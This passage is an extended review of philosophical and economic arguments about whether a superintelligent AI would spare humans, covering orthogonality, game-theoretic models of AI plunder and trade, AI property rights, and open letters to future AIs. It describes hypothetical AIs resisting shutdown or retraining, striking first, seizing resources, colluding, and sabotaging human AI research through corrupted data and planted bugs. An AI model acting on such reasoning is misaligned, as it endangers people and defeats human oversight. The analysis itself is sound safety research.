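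An internalist could reply that the unmoved AI lacks a piece of knowledge and so is not superintelligent. This narrows the definition of "superintelligent" but does not reduce the danger, because the AI would be just as good at planning. Some philosophers make the bolder claim that moral reasons by their nature motivate any rational agent who is aware of them. Dung's point about definitions does not refute this claim, but its defenders would have to call the unmoved AI irrational. Like Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, the AI could be irrational in that sense and still be very good at getting what it wants.

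Designers might be able to supply the missing motive. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) discusses Bostrom's proposal to build a superintelligence whose goal is to do whatever is morally right, in the hope that it would understand this better than we do. If it concluded that there were probably no suitable moral truths, it could instead try to do what humanity would want if we were more the people we wished we were, or shut down. The engineers would rely on the AI's intelligence to work out what is right, but they would still have to make it care about doing it, a hard problem that the optimists had hoped to avoid.

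### Vague goals and conflicting goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even a paperclip maximiser might become ethical because its goal is vague. The goal doesn't specify whether a staple counts as a paperclip, whether a clip 20 nanometres long does, or whether an ordinary clip still counts if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

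If an AI revises its final goal to meet some further standard, that standard looks like its real final goal. Without such a standard, the revision is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is for the AI to look for a version of its goal that coheres with its beliefs and its other plans, with all of them open to revision.

Coherence has to extend over time, because a coherent planner needs its future selves to cooperate. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense, like Parfit's man, does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will care very much and try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.

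Petersen argues that for software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the AI should seek coherence with everything that will carry on its project. It should also treat its designers as earlier participants in that project. If its designers wanted paperclips to hold paper together, the AI will want to make useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the AI will see that the scientist's goals grew out of other people's, and will take those into account too. Eventually the AI weighs everyone's goals against one another, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

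The backward step looks the weakest. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because they will act on them, but it has no similar reason to adopt the goals of whoever came before it. Petersen himself notes that evolution steers humans towards reproduction by making eating and mating rewarding. People who understand this still use contraception, and doing so is not incoherent. They know what evolution steers them towards but don't adopt it as their own goal, as Dung's argument would predict.

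The first part of the argument is stronger, because an AI that understands people may well interpret a vague instruction as they meant it. Thorstad asked a language model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the point of a cure is to end suffering and save lives. This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but much weaker evidence of how a powerful AI would behave.

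Petersen also accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering, so coherence alone may not make an agent ethical. His argument does not cover an AI with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of one alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent.

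Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, also expects moral reasoning to complicate an AI's motives, but he sees a realistic possibility that a superintelligence would be unable to act because the goals it might adopt would conflict. He thinks it is too early for firm conclusions. A paralysed AI would spare humans and stop expanding, but it would not rescue anyone, and its makers would probably alter it until it acted. If Dung is right that an AI can understand moral goals without adopting any, the conflict might never arise, even in an AI that knew every argument in ethics.

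### Whether some abilities require some goals

Dung thinks that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent can have or learn certain abilities only if it has certain goals. Present methods give some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. This can work well for almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that scored more points than playing properly.

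It is unclear whether this freedom extends to the wide range of real-world tasks a superintelligence could handle. If only some rewards can produce such broad ability, that would also limit the goals a superintelligence could have. The argument also may not apply to other training methods, since it is less clear what would count as the final goal of a system that learned in another way.

Railton's view that intelligence grows out of trust and cooperation in effect assumes that there are real limits on the goals a superintelligence could have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic", because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between an agent's intelligence and its values. But limits on goals need not favour humans. Perhaps nothing can become superintelligent without curiosity and some willingness to cooperate,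 but an AI could have both and still care only about other AIs.

Häggström borrows an analogy from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goal is a point that moves as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere, whereas under the Tall Order it always ends up at the one true morality. There could also be a modest number of places where it could settle, some good for humans and some terrible. Designers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

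### A moral AI could still expand

If a superintelligence found the true morality and acted on it, what it did would depend on what that morality required. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats a good result for humans as a separate assumption. An AI that followed Kant would not lie to people or kill them, but it might not care whether they had good lives in a world designed for AIs. One that followed John Rawls would design society as if it did not know which position it would occupy, and so would look after the worst off. But it might not include humans among the possible positions, just as most people who try this thought experiment do not include cows. Even Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, although they do not advocate it.

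Moral theories differ just as much about expansion. Total utilitarians believe we should maximize total happiness. An AI that agreed would want to use every star system to create more happy minds, so, like the linear agent in the previous section, it would never have enough. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and second. Human brains are far less efficient than that, so the AI would have a moral reason to convert us into hedonium too.

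Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the entire accessible universe becomes hedonium and humans keep the Milky Way. This would sacrifice only about one part in a hundred billion of the total pleasure, since a hundred billion other galaxies would remain. But a strict utilitarian AI would reject the compromise because it would still lose a galaxy's worth of happiness. Häggström points out that humans could choose the compromise only if they could still decide the AI's values, which they could not do if the AI was bound to follow the true morality.

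Researchers have proposed theories of this general kind for machines. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* defends an ethics that judges acts by their consequences, chiefly how well they fulfil preferences, and gives beings moral standing on a continuous scale. An AI with this ethics could have a reason to fill space with minds whose preferences are easy to fulfil, and humans would not necessarily rank near the top of the scale of moral standing.

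Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) warn in *Which consequentialism?* that consequentialist theories contain many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. One of these, how to count additional lives, matters greatly for expansion. An AI that wanted the highest average happiness would have no reason to create new minds unless they would be happier than the existing average, but it would have a disturbing reason to get rid of unhappy ones. Another AI might value the happiness of existing people but see no value in creating additional happy people. It would have no duty to fill the universe, although it could still want distant resources to protect the people who already exist.

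An AI that respected rights would not convert humans into anything without their consent, but expanding into empty space may violate nobody's rights. To stop expanding, it would also have to accept a limit on what it may take, such as a duty to leave a fair share for others, including those who do not exist yet. It might then leave most of the galaxy alone even if it could put the resources to good use. A total utilitarian AI would consider this a terrible wrong, because those resources could have supported many happy lives.

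## Restraint towards humans from trade, rivalry and patience

An AI with no concern for humans may still want things that humans make. If robbing humans would cut off the supply, it has a selfish reason to leave them part of what they own. This would be instrumental restraint, which can also restrain rulers and bandits who have no kindness.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks how far such restraint would protect people from a superintelligence. He sets out four games between humans and an AI, using the example of a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc, which humans own. He grants the pessimists most of their assumptions. The AI is acquisitive, gives human welfare no weight and, in every game but the first, is too strong for any government to punish. It can also control any other AIs it puts to work, unlike the AI in Joshua Gans's model,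 which limits itself because it might lose control of them. Humans generally do worse in each game than in the one before.

### Punishment and flight

In the first game, the AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans can either let it go or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example with a fine or a limit on its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, and worst if it steals and is punished. The humans will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than by tolerating the theft. If they would lose 30 from a theft and 10 from punishing it, the AI can tell that they would punish it, so it buys. If they would lose only 5 from the theft, the AI can tell that they would let it go, so it steals. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

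The second game removes the power to punish but adds rivals. Several equally strong AIs each control a territory and can rob people only there. In every period the local AI can pay for zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking some of it without paying. The humans see what it has done and can stay or move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. Thompson assumes that they put up with skimming but leave for good if the AI ever steals everything. The AI never pays, because skimming gains it more. It skims if it cares enough about later periods, and otherwise steals everything once and gets much less from then on.

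Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if people can reach another territory and will lose less there. He suggests a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. But if the AIs agree not to compete, or one becomes much stronger than the rest, people have no better territory to move to.

### A monopolist with a lasting stake

In the third game, a single AI rules everyone and the humans have no moves. Each year the AI can pay for zinc, steal everything, or tax, which means taking a part and giving nothing in return. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a dominant ruler has a stake in the prosperity of the people it rules. Humans go on making zinc if they expect to keep some of it, but they have little reason to make more once the AI has taken everything.

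Suppose that the AI gains S this year if it takes everything, or T every year if it taxes, and that after plundering the humans it can get only s a year from them. The discount factor d is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the AI values the next year compared with this one, and a patient agent's is close to 1. Taxing forever is worth

T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

Plundering now is worth

S + ds + d²s + … = S + ds/(1 − d)

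The AI taxes if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, which rearranges to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The second game leads to the same condition, with skimming in place of taxing.

If S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5, then 95d must be at least 80, so d must be at least 0.84. An AI that taxes gives up 80 this year and gets an extra 15 in every later year. Someone with a discount factor of 0.84 would be equally happy with 100 now or about 119 next year, so the AI would not have to be especially patient to hold back.

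Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because a digital mind can have backups and has no natural lifespan. However, an AI could live for a million years and still care mostly about how many paperclips it makes this year. Even a patient AI would also have to expect to keep control of the humans before it had reason to restrain itself. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95, but it sees a 30 percent chance each year that a rival will take over. Next year's tax is then worth 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, of the same tax today. That is below the 0.84 needed for restraint, so the AI plunders the humans now instead of taxing them.

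Some researchers hope to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because in his model a powerful AI that does not care about the future takes everything at once.

Patience does not make the AI stop expanding. The AI taxes the humans because that gets it more zinc in the long run, and it can use the zinc to grow. An AI patient enough to tax the humans could also find it worthwhile to launch probes that take decades to bring any benefit.

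The AI's stake in human output also doesn't guarantee people a good life. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, but argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output in the long run, and would avoid torture that lowered it. By this logic, the AI would have a reason to raise children, who will work later, but it would support people too old or ill to work only if the workers would produce less without them.

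### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth game, the AI no longer has a lasting stake in the humans' zinc. It has only one chance to take the zinc, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to it, so it has no reason to tax lightly to protect next year's revenue. Thompson adapts this game from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

This time the humans move first. They can produce a large surplus of zinc or just enough to live on. They don't produce a surplus because the AI would steal it. The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc that they promise to make later. Stealing so little is not worth the trouble. If the AI pays, the humans keep their promise, because the AI would seize what they had if they broke it.

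The AI pays the humans in advance for the zinc if its value, discounted for the wait, is at least what the AI would gain by ignoring them. If the zinc is worth 10 on delivery and ignoring the humans is worth 8, the AI's discount factor over the wait must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone, but they stay poor because any surplus would attract a thief.

The humans have an advantage because the AI can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. But the AI in this game can only steal, trade or ignore them, while a real AI could also threaten to kill people who refused to work. It would then have reason to pay in advance only if that were cheaper than forcing them, which might be true of inventive work that is hard to supervise but seems less likely for mining.

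Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is impatient. But the last three games also assume that the AI would lose something valuable if the humans stopped producing.

### When machines can replace the humans

In the third game, plunder is unattractive because the AI gets only 5 a year afterward. That figure depends on the AI leaving the land, mines and power plants to the impoverished humans. It could instead remove the humans and put its own machines there.

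Let R be what those machines would yield each year after upkeep. R replaces s, so the AI taxes only if d(S − R) ≥ S − T. With S at 100 and T at 20 as before, the patience the AI needs rises quickly as R grows.

| Yearly gain after plunder | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | None |

Once R is greater than T, the AI does better by taking everything from the humans, however patient it is. It gets more this year from what it takes, and more in every later year by using machines instead of humans.

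Patience can even make conquest more likely. Suppose that conquering the humans would destroy or use up resources worth 100, cancelling out the plunder, and that the machines would then yield 25 a year from the following year. The AI would lose 20 in tax this year and gain an extra 5 in each later year, so it would spare the humans only if its discount factor were 0.8 or lower. A more patient AI would conquer them, and a one-off loss from conquest, however large, would not deter an AI that was patient enough.

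Thompson expects humans to remain useful because of comparative advantage, the principle behind Hall's example of widgets and doohickeys. Even if the AI were better than humans at making zinc, its processing power might be more valuable for interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to humans.

Yudkowsky accepts the principle but denies that it would protect anyone. He illustrates the principle with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

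The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living and working in Sylvania. Suppose Freedonia could replace them with its own workers, who eat no more than they do. In the 45 hours that Sylvanians need to make 45 hot dogs, Freedonians would make 75. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, but conquest would give it everything its workers could produce in Sylvania.

Comparative advantage does not ensure that the weaker party can live on what it earns from trade. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which owners could still send to the glue factory once there were cars. A horse can still pull a cart, but its work may be worth less than its hay. Yudkowsky also argues that Europeans could not always gain more by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land.

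A superintelligence that could use all the Sun's light would gain more from trading with humans than from taking their share only if they turned that light into something it valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky, who likens that share to $77 of a billionaire's fortune, thinks it would be odd if they did.

Which of them is right depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at every useful task. If it is short of computer chips, it finds fewer primes whenever it uses chips to steer maintenance robots. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI could hire them to look after its servers and pay them with, say, the formula for a vaccine. But if it is short of energy, humans are using up what it needs most, and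 it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let them "starve in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI short of energy would develop fusion reactors, after which chips might be the bottleneck again. That could protect humans for a while. But an AI that could build its own chip factories would turn land, metal and energy into chips and again compete with humans for things they need.

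Empty territory could also delay the danger. While the AI has few machines and plenty of unused land, it loses little by leaving inhabited land alone, because the machines would be nearly as productive elsewhere. R is really only the extra amount the machines would produce on inhabited land. That amount rises as the AI fills the best empty sites, so an AI that kept expanding could eventually have reason to take the humans' land.

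### Reward and punishment between unequals

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat humans well: the AI might find kindness useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. It concludes that none of these is likely to be enough without deliberate design. In a talk reported in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), Fox explained that an agent finds kindness useful when others can monitor, punish and reward it, which humans may be unable to do to a superintelligence. LessWrong's wiki entry *Benevolence*, which Fox helped to edit, says that kindness is useful to an AI only when humans are about as powerful as it is.

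Thompson's games suggest that this last condition is too strict. His monopolist could crush the humans but does better by letting them keep some of their zinc. The humans need no military strength to reward it, because they do so by continuing to work. But they lose this power once machines can do the work for less, and then Fox and Shulman's pessimism is justified.

Punishment and flight deter only the thefts that people notice. The humans in Thompson's games know when the AI has robbed them, but a superintelligence might be able to take zinc through undetected fraud, or weaken a rival territory so that people no longer wanted to flee there.

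Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might poison their air while pursuing its own projects. He suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less, and that the more harm it did, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But if the AI really needs nothing humans have, it is hard to see what they could offer, however strong their reason to pay.

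Among people, cooperation that begins in self-interest sometimes turns into real concern. The LessWrong entry calls this a Kantian shift and considers it unlikely in a powerful AI, because such an AI would protect its existing goals. If so, centuries of profitable trade with humans might leave the AI as indifferent to them as it was at the start.

### Property and contract rights for AIs

Before any AI is that powerful, there may be a period when it is strong enough to threaten humans but not sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more likely during this period, but that present law makes it less likely. AIs are the property of the companies that make them. A company has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain an AI that pursues goals of its own, and the state would back the company. The AI therefore has a strong incentive to strike first.

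They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein find that a law against deleting AIs would be an unreliable remedy. Such a law would let humans go on exploiting AIs while treating them somewhat better. An AI would obey only if the law left it with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if it left them with more than 3,000. The law can divide the value of a successful attack to satisfy both sides if that value is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, since every protection for the AI leaves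 them with less.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Both sides gain from small deals like this, and a court could make either side keep them. A single treaty promising not to fight would not work, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts.

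In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the sides discount very little between trades. If d is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Hardly anyone is that patient if the sides trade once a year, but if they trade every day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough. This supports the proposal if AIs would make deals constantly.

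In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects that AIs able to plan and act independently will arrive soon, and that some will have goals their makers did not intend. He thinks the usual proposal, to stop such AIs from gaining independence, gives them reasons to deceive people or escape, and that legal freedom would let them pursue their goals openly instead. Legal freedom would not remove every reason for crime, because an AI with a bank account could still gain from undiscovered fraud.

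*The case for AI property rights* adds that AIs might respect human property to protect their own. If a group of AIs robbed humans, each member would worry about being robbed next, and others would stop working and investing. This would deter AIs that could not agree on who was safe. But humans and AIs are easy to tell apart, so AIs might agree to rob only humans. European settlers made a similar distinction when they took land from Native Americans but kept property secure among themselves.

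Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a gap like the one between humans and a superintelligence, and in both cases neither side could easily replace the people on the other.

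Even when peace is better for both sides, the stronger one can demand most of the benefits. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, it could expect about 98 percent from fighting, so a peaceful agreement would leave humans with at most about 2 percent.

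Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal would not protect humans from an AI so powerful that it could defeat them with almost no losses and had no use for their work. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They also admit that it does not ensure peace with weaker AIs. Contract rights turn the game into what economists call a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will, but to attack if it expects an attack. They suggest granting the rights while AIs are still weak, because humans would be giving up profits, which AIs could take as a sign of good faith.

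The most serious risk is that rights would postpone a war and make it worse. An AI that humans had some chance of defeating might trade peacefully for years, use the proceeds to become stronger, and attack once it no longer needed them. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and the law could forbid them from buying weapons and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules, if humans noticed and could impose a penalty that mattered to it. Humans could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, so that it would gain less from conquest.

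## Reasons an AI might fear its own growth

Trade and punishment protect humans only while humans have something to offer an AI or some way to hurt it. An AI might have other reasons for instrumental restraint that do not depend on human strength. To grow, it may need to create helpers or successors more powerful than itself, which could do to it what people fear it will do to them. It might also worry about making a mistake it cannot undo, or about who is watching.

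### An AI that dares not create a stronger one

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans starts from a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The strong lose nothing by taking, and the weak cannot join forces. Gans adds an AI that wants paperclips and owns nothing. The AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than every human and if more resources would still help it make paperclips even when it holds them all. If it runs out of uses for resources sooner, some are left for humans. For example, an AI that can make paperclips only from metal has no use for forests, although it could invest in finding a way to use wood.

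Gaining power also uses up resources. Suppose 100 people own 10 units each, and the AI must become a little stronger to rob each one in turn. Becoming strong enough to rob the weakest person uses 0.2 units, the next step uses 0.4, and so on. The AI stops at about the fiftieth person, because robbing the next would use 10.2 units and bring in 10. If the amount rose by only 0.05 units each time, robbing even the strongest person would use just 5, and the AI would take everything. The AI can use only what it has already taken for each step, so its first steps must require almost no resources.

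Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. He defends this by analogy with the division of labour among people. A paperclip AI could switch on a researcher that works out how to turn wood into usable metal, or a power-seeker that tears down buildings for their metal. But because the power-seeker's only goal is power, it would use whatever it seized to become stronger, and would soon be able to rob the paperclip AI, which would then make no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the power-seeker on. It does switch on researchers, which are too weak to rob it and have the same reason not to create a power-seeker.

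Gans concludes that such AIs would get all their resources through voluntary trade, so they could not make humans worse off. That is too strong, because a trade can hurt people who take no part in it, such as the neighbours of a landowner who sells the AI a forest. The AI would also keep growing. It avoids creating anything that could overpower it, but that gives it no reason to leave an unowned asteroid alone.

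An AI could try to avoid this problem by building a power-seeker whose goal is to hand over the power it takes. Gans replies that this would work only if the power-seeker stopped once it had done its job. If it saw any chance that its maker would need it again, it would keep itself running and gather more power just in case, much as Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Gans has no answer to a second objection, that a single AI might become more powerful and keep its original goals. Such an AI would need no specialist, so it would again gather power for itself and might take everything. Thompson assumes an AI strong enough to control its sub-agents, and Gans's result does not hold for such an AI.

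The result also depends on betrayal being certain. Governments arm soldiers who could overthrow them because they think the protection is worth the risk. An AI that thought a power-seeker would probably stay loyal might take a similar risk.

### A successor with different goals

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on specialists. Salib, who also co-wrote the proposal for AI property rights, first posted the paper in May 2023, and Lawfare published it a year later. He argues that a stronger AI threatens its maker for the same reasons that a superintelligence threatens humans. For example, if a paperclip AI built a more capable AI to collect steel, the new AI might dismantle the hardware its maker runs on.

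Giving the successor the same goal does not necessarily help. If the first AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will want to be the one making them, and the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards an AI for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere.

An AI could try to give its successor the same goals by training it with the same reward, but an AI may not end up wanting what its reward measured. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal, while its successor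 discovers that casting is faster and comes to care about casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see the result as a disaster. The first AI can't write its own goal into the successor, because current training methods leave an AI's goals scattered across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

It could, however, copy those numbers exactly. A copy has the same goals even if nobody can read them. If the AI wants metal bent and doesn't care who bends it, a million copies could work on it together. Salib replies that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members did not intend. This is a much weaker reason to hold back than the fear of a hostile successor, and a million copies with factories would already be a large expansion.

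Faster hardware is another fairly safe way to grow. Salib accepts that it carries less risk, but he points out that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. In *Message to Any Future AI*, a letter he hopes AIs will read, Turchin (2021) advises a young AI to grow by buying hardware, learning and adding modules, and to avoid redesigning itself. He argues that a flawed successor would be worse for the AI than being switched off, because humans would probably correct the AI's faults and restart it, whereas the successor would never let anyone replace it. An AI could follow this advice and still fill the solar system with machinery.

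### How long the fear would last

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of their supplement, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib agrees that being smarter would help, but thinks an AI would first want to solve alignment, which here means making sure its successor shares its goals.

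What an AI does therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning its successors. If it can improve itself first, it does so until it sees the danger. If it sees the danger first, it waits from the start. If it can align its successors first, it never needs to pause.

Salib thinks seeing the danger of a stronger AI is easier than advancing AI research, and that alignment is harder than both. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, could explain why an AI should fear a stronger one but did not seem very good at machine learning research. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at about the human level, if AIs can influence it. But a model that can explain the danger may not act on it.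 It might explain perfectly why its successor could replace it, and still help its developers build one because they asked.

An AI that solves alignment loses its reason to hold back from improving itself. Salib finds this less worrying than it sounds, because if alignment is easy for AIs, humans should be able to solve it too. That doesn't necessarily follow, since an AI might be able to run thousands of experiments on copies of itself. Its solution would also protect its own goals, not ours. Salib accepts that if humans themselves pushed AI beyond the human level, those AIs would probably solve alignment before we did. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect restraint from an AI about as capable as a person than from a superintelligence.

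The AI's values also affect how much risk it will take. Suppose it has 10 units of resources. A successor that shares its goals would let it use 100, and a hostile one would leave it with 1. The table shows how likely the successor would have to be to share the AI's goals for building it to be worthwhile.

| How the AI values resources | No rivals | 60 percent chance that a rival wins first |
|---|---|---|
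| Linear (constant returns) | 9 percent | 4 percent |
| Logarithmic (diminishing returns) | 50 percent | 20 percent |

In the second column, a victorious rival also leaves the AI with 1 unit. A paperclip maximiser, whose utility is linear, would accept a gamble it expected to lose nine times out of ten. Competition makes both kinds of AI more reckless, because waiting is no longer safe. An AI without rivals could keep working on alignment until the odds improved, and a patient one would lose little by the delay.

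Salib hopes that AIs could avoid a race more easily than humans can. They might show one another their code, or predict one another's choices because they are copies, and at first there might be only a few of them. Turchin suggests that rival AIs could merge into one, which would pursue all their goals in proportion to the resources each contributed. But an agreement among AIs could endanger people. Salib suggests that AIs might also stop humans from building better AIs, by corrupting data, planting bugs and damaging hardware. They would have a second motive to do so, since developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one.

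### Keeping humans in case they turn out to be useful

An AI that expects to learn a great deal more might hesitate to destroy something it cannot replace. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this case in *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AIs. The letter updates *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, which the economist James Miller, Häggström and two colleagues wrote in 2023. An AI that spares humans and the biosphere can still destroy them later, but it may find it difficult or impossible to bring them back once they are gone. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

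Let k be what it costs the AI to keep humans, r what it would cost to restore them, and p the chance that it will later want them enough to pay for restoring them. Keeping them is cheaper on average if

k < p × r

If restoring humans would cost 1,000 times as much as keeping them, the AI should keep them whenever p is above 0.1 percent.

Turchin estimates that k could be tiny. He allows 10 tons of space station per person, or about 100 billion tons for everyone, which is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily reachable solid matter in the inner solar system. But Earth makes up about half of that matter, so sparing the planet would mean giving up far more material than sparing its people. Turchin admits that an AI in a hurry to surround the Sun with machinery might take Earth apart, although he points out that Earth's strong gravity could make asteroids easier to mine.

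Keeping a record of humanity would take even fewer resources. Turchin thinks a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold the information. If the AI could use it to rebuild people with only ten times the resources needed to keep them alive, p would have to be above 10 percent before keeping them alive was worthwhile. Option value gives the AI a reason to make sure it can have humans later, but a good enough archive might ensure that without any living humans. Turchin suggests that an AI that needs our atoms could upload human minds first and recreate Earth afterward. Chakrabarti asks any AI determined to destroy the biosphere to check first that it can restore it.

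An AI that preserved humans would not have to treat them well, because a small captive population would keep most of their option value. A commenter on the 2023 letter worried that arguments for preserving humans might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

Sparing humans can also close off options for the AI, since they might shut it down permanently. Turchin replies that as long as an AI depends on power stations run by people, killing those people would also shut off its computers. Once it has its own infrastructure, it has little to fear from them. He thinks the period when humans are still dangerous but no longer necessary would be very short, if it existed at all. His argument is weaker if humans could build a rival superintelligence, which would be dangerous even to an AI with its own power supply.

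The advice to avoid irreversible acts doesn't clearly favor or oppose expansion. Turchin tells the AI to postpone such acts until it has finished improving itself and explored the whole universe. An AI that agreed might leave distant planets intact, but it would have to send probes everywhere to study them.

### Unseen observers

An AI cannot easily rule out that someone is testing it in a simulation. According to Turchin, Rolf Nelson proposed using this doubt in 2007. Nelson promised that if humans ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would run simulated copies of hostile AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI could not then tell whether it was one of the copies. Turchin adds that simulations could be nested, so an AI that broke out of one could not be sure it had reached the real world.

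Turchin asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on treating humans well. If it would lose everything by failing the test, even an AI that values resources linearly should do this as long as it sees more than a one-in-a-million chance that it is being tested. For an AI that accepts Bostrom's argument that most minds like its own would be simulated, Turchin thinks the chance of being in a simulation is probably above half.

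But the AI also has to guess what the simulators want. They might be studying how quickly an AI can conquer a planet, and might switch off slow ones. Pascal's wager holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and the usual objection to it is the same: a different god might reward the opposite behaviour. Turchin answers that the choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later, but killing them can't be undone. That is a fair reply about extinction, but it gives the AI no reason to grow slowly. He puts the chance that his message, or a better one like it, would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 percent.

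### Stronger powers

Chakrabarti gives several reasons why an AI should worry about powers it has not met yet. A rival AI that shares human values might be hiding from it. Aliens might find out how it treated its makers and use that to decide whether to trust it. They might also object to anyone rebuilding planets and stars, which gives an AI a reason to limit its expansion as well as to spare humans.

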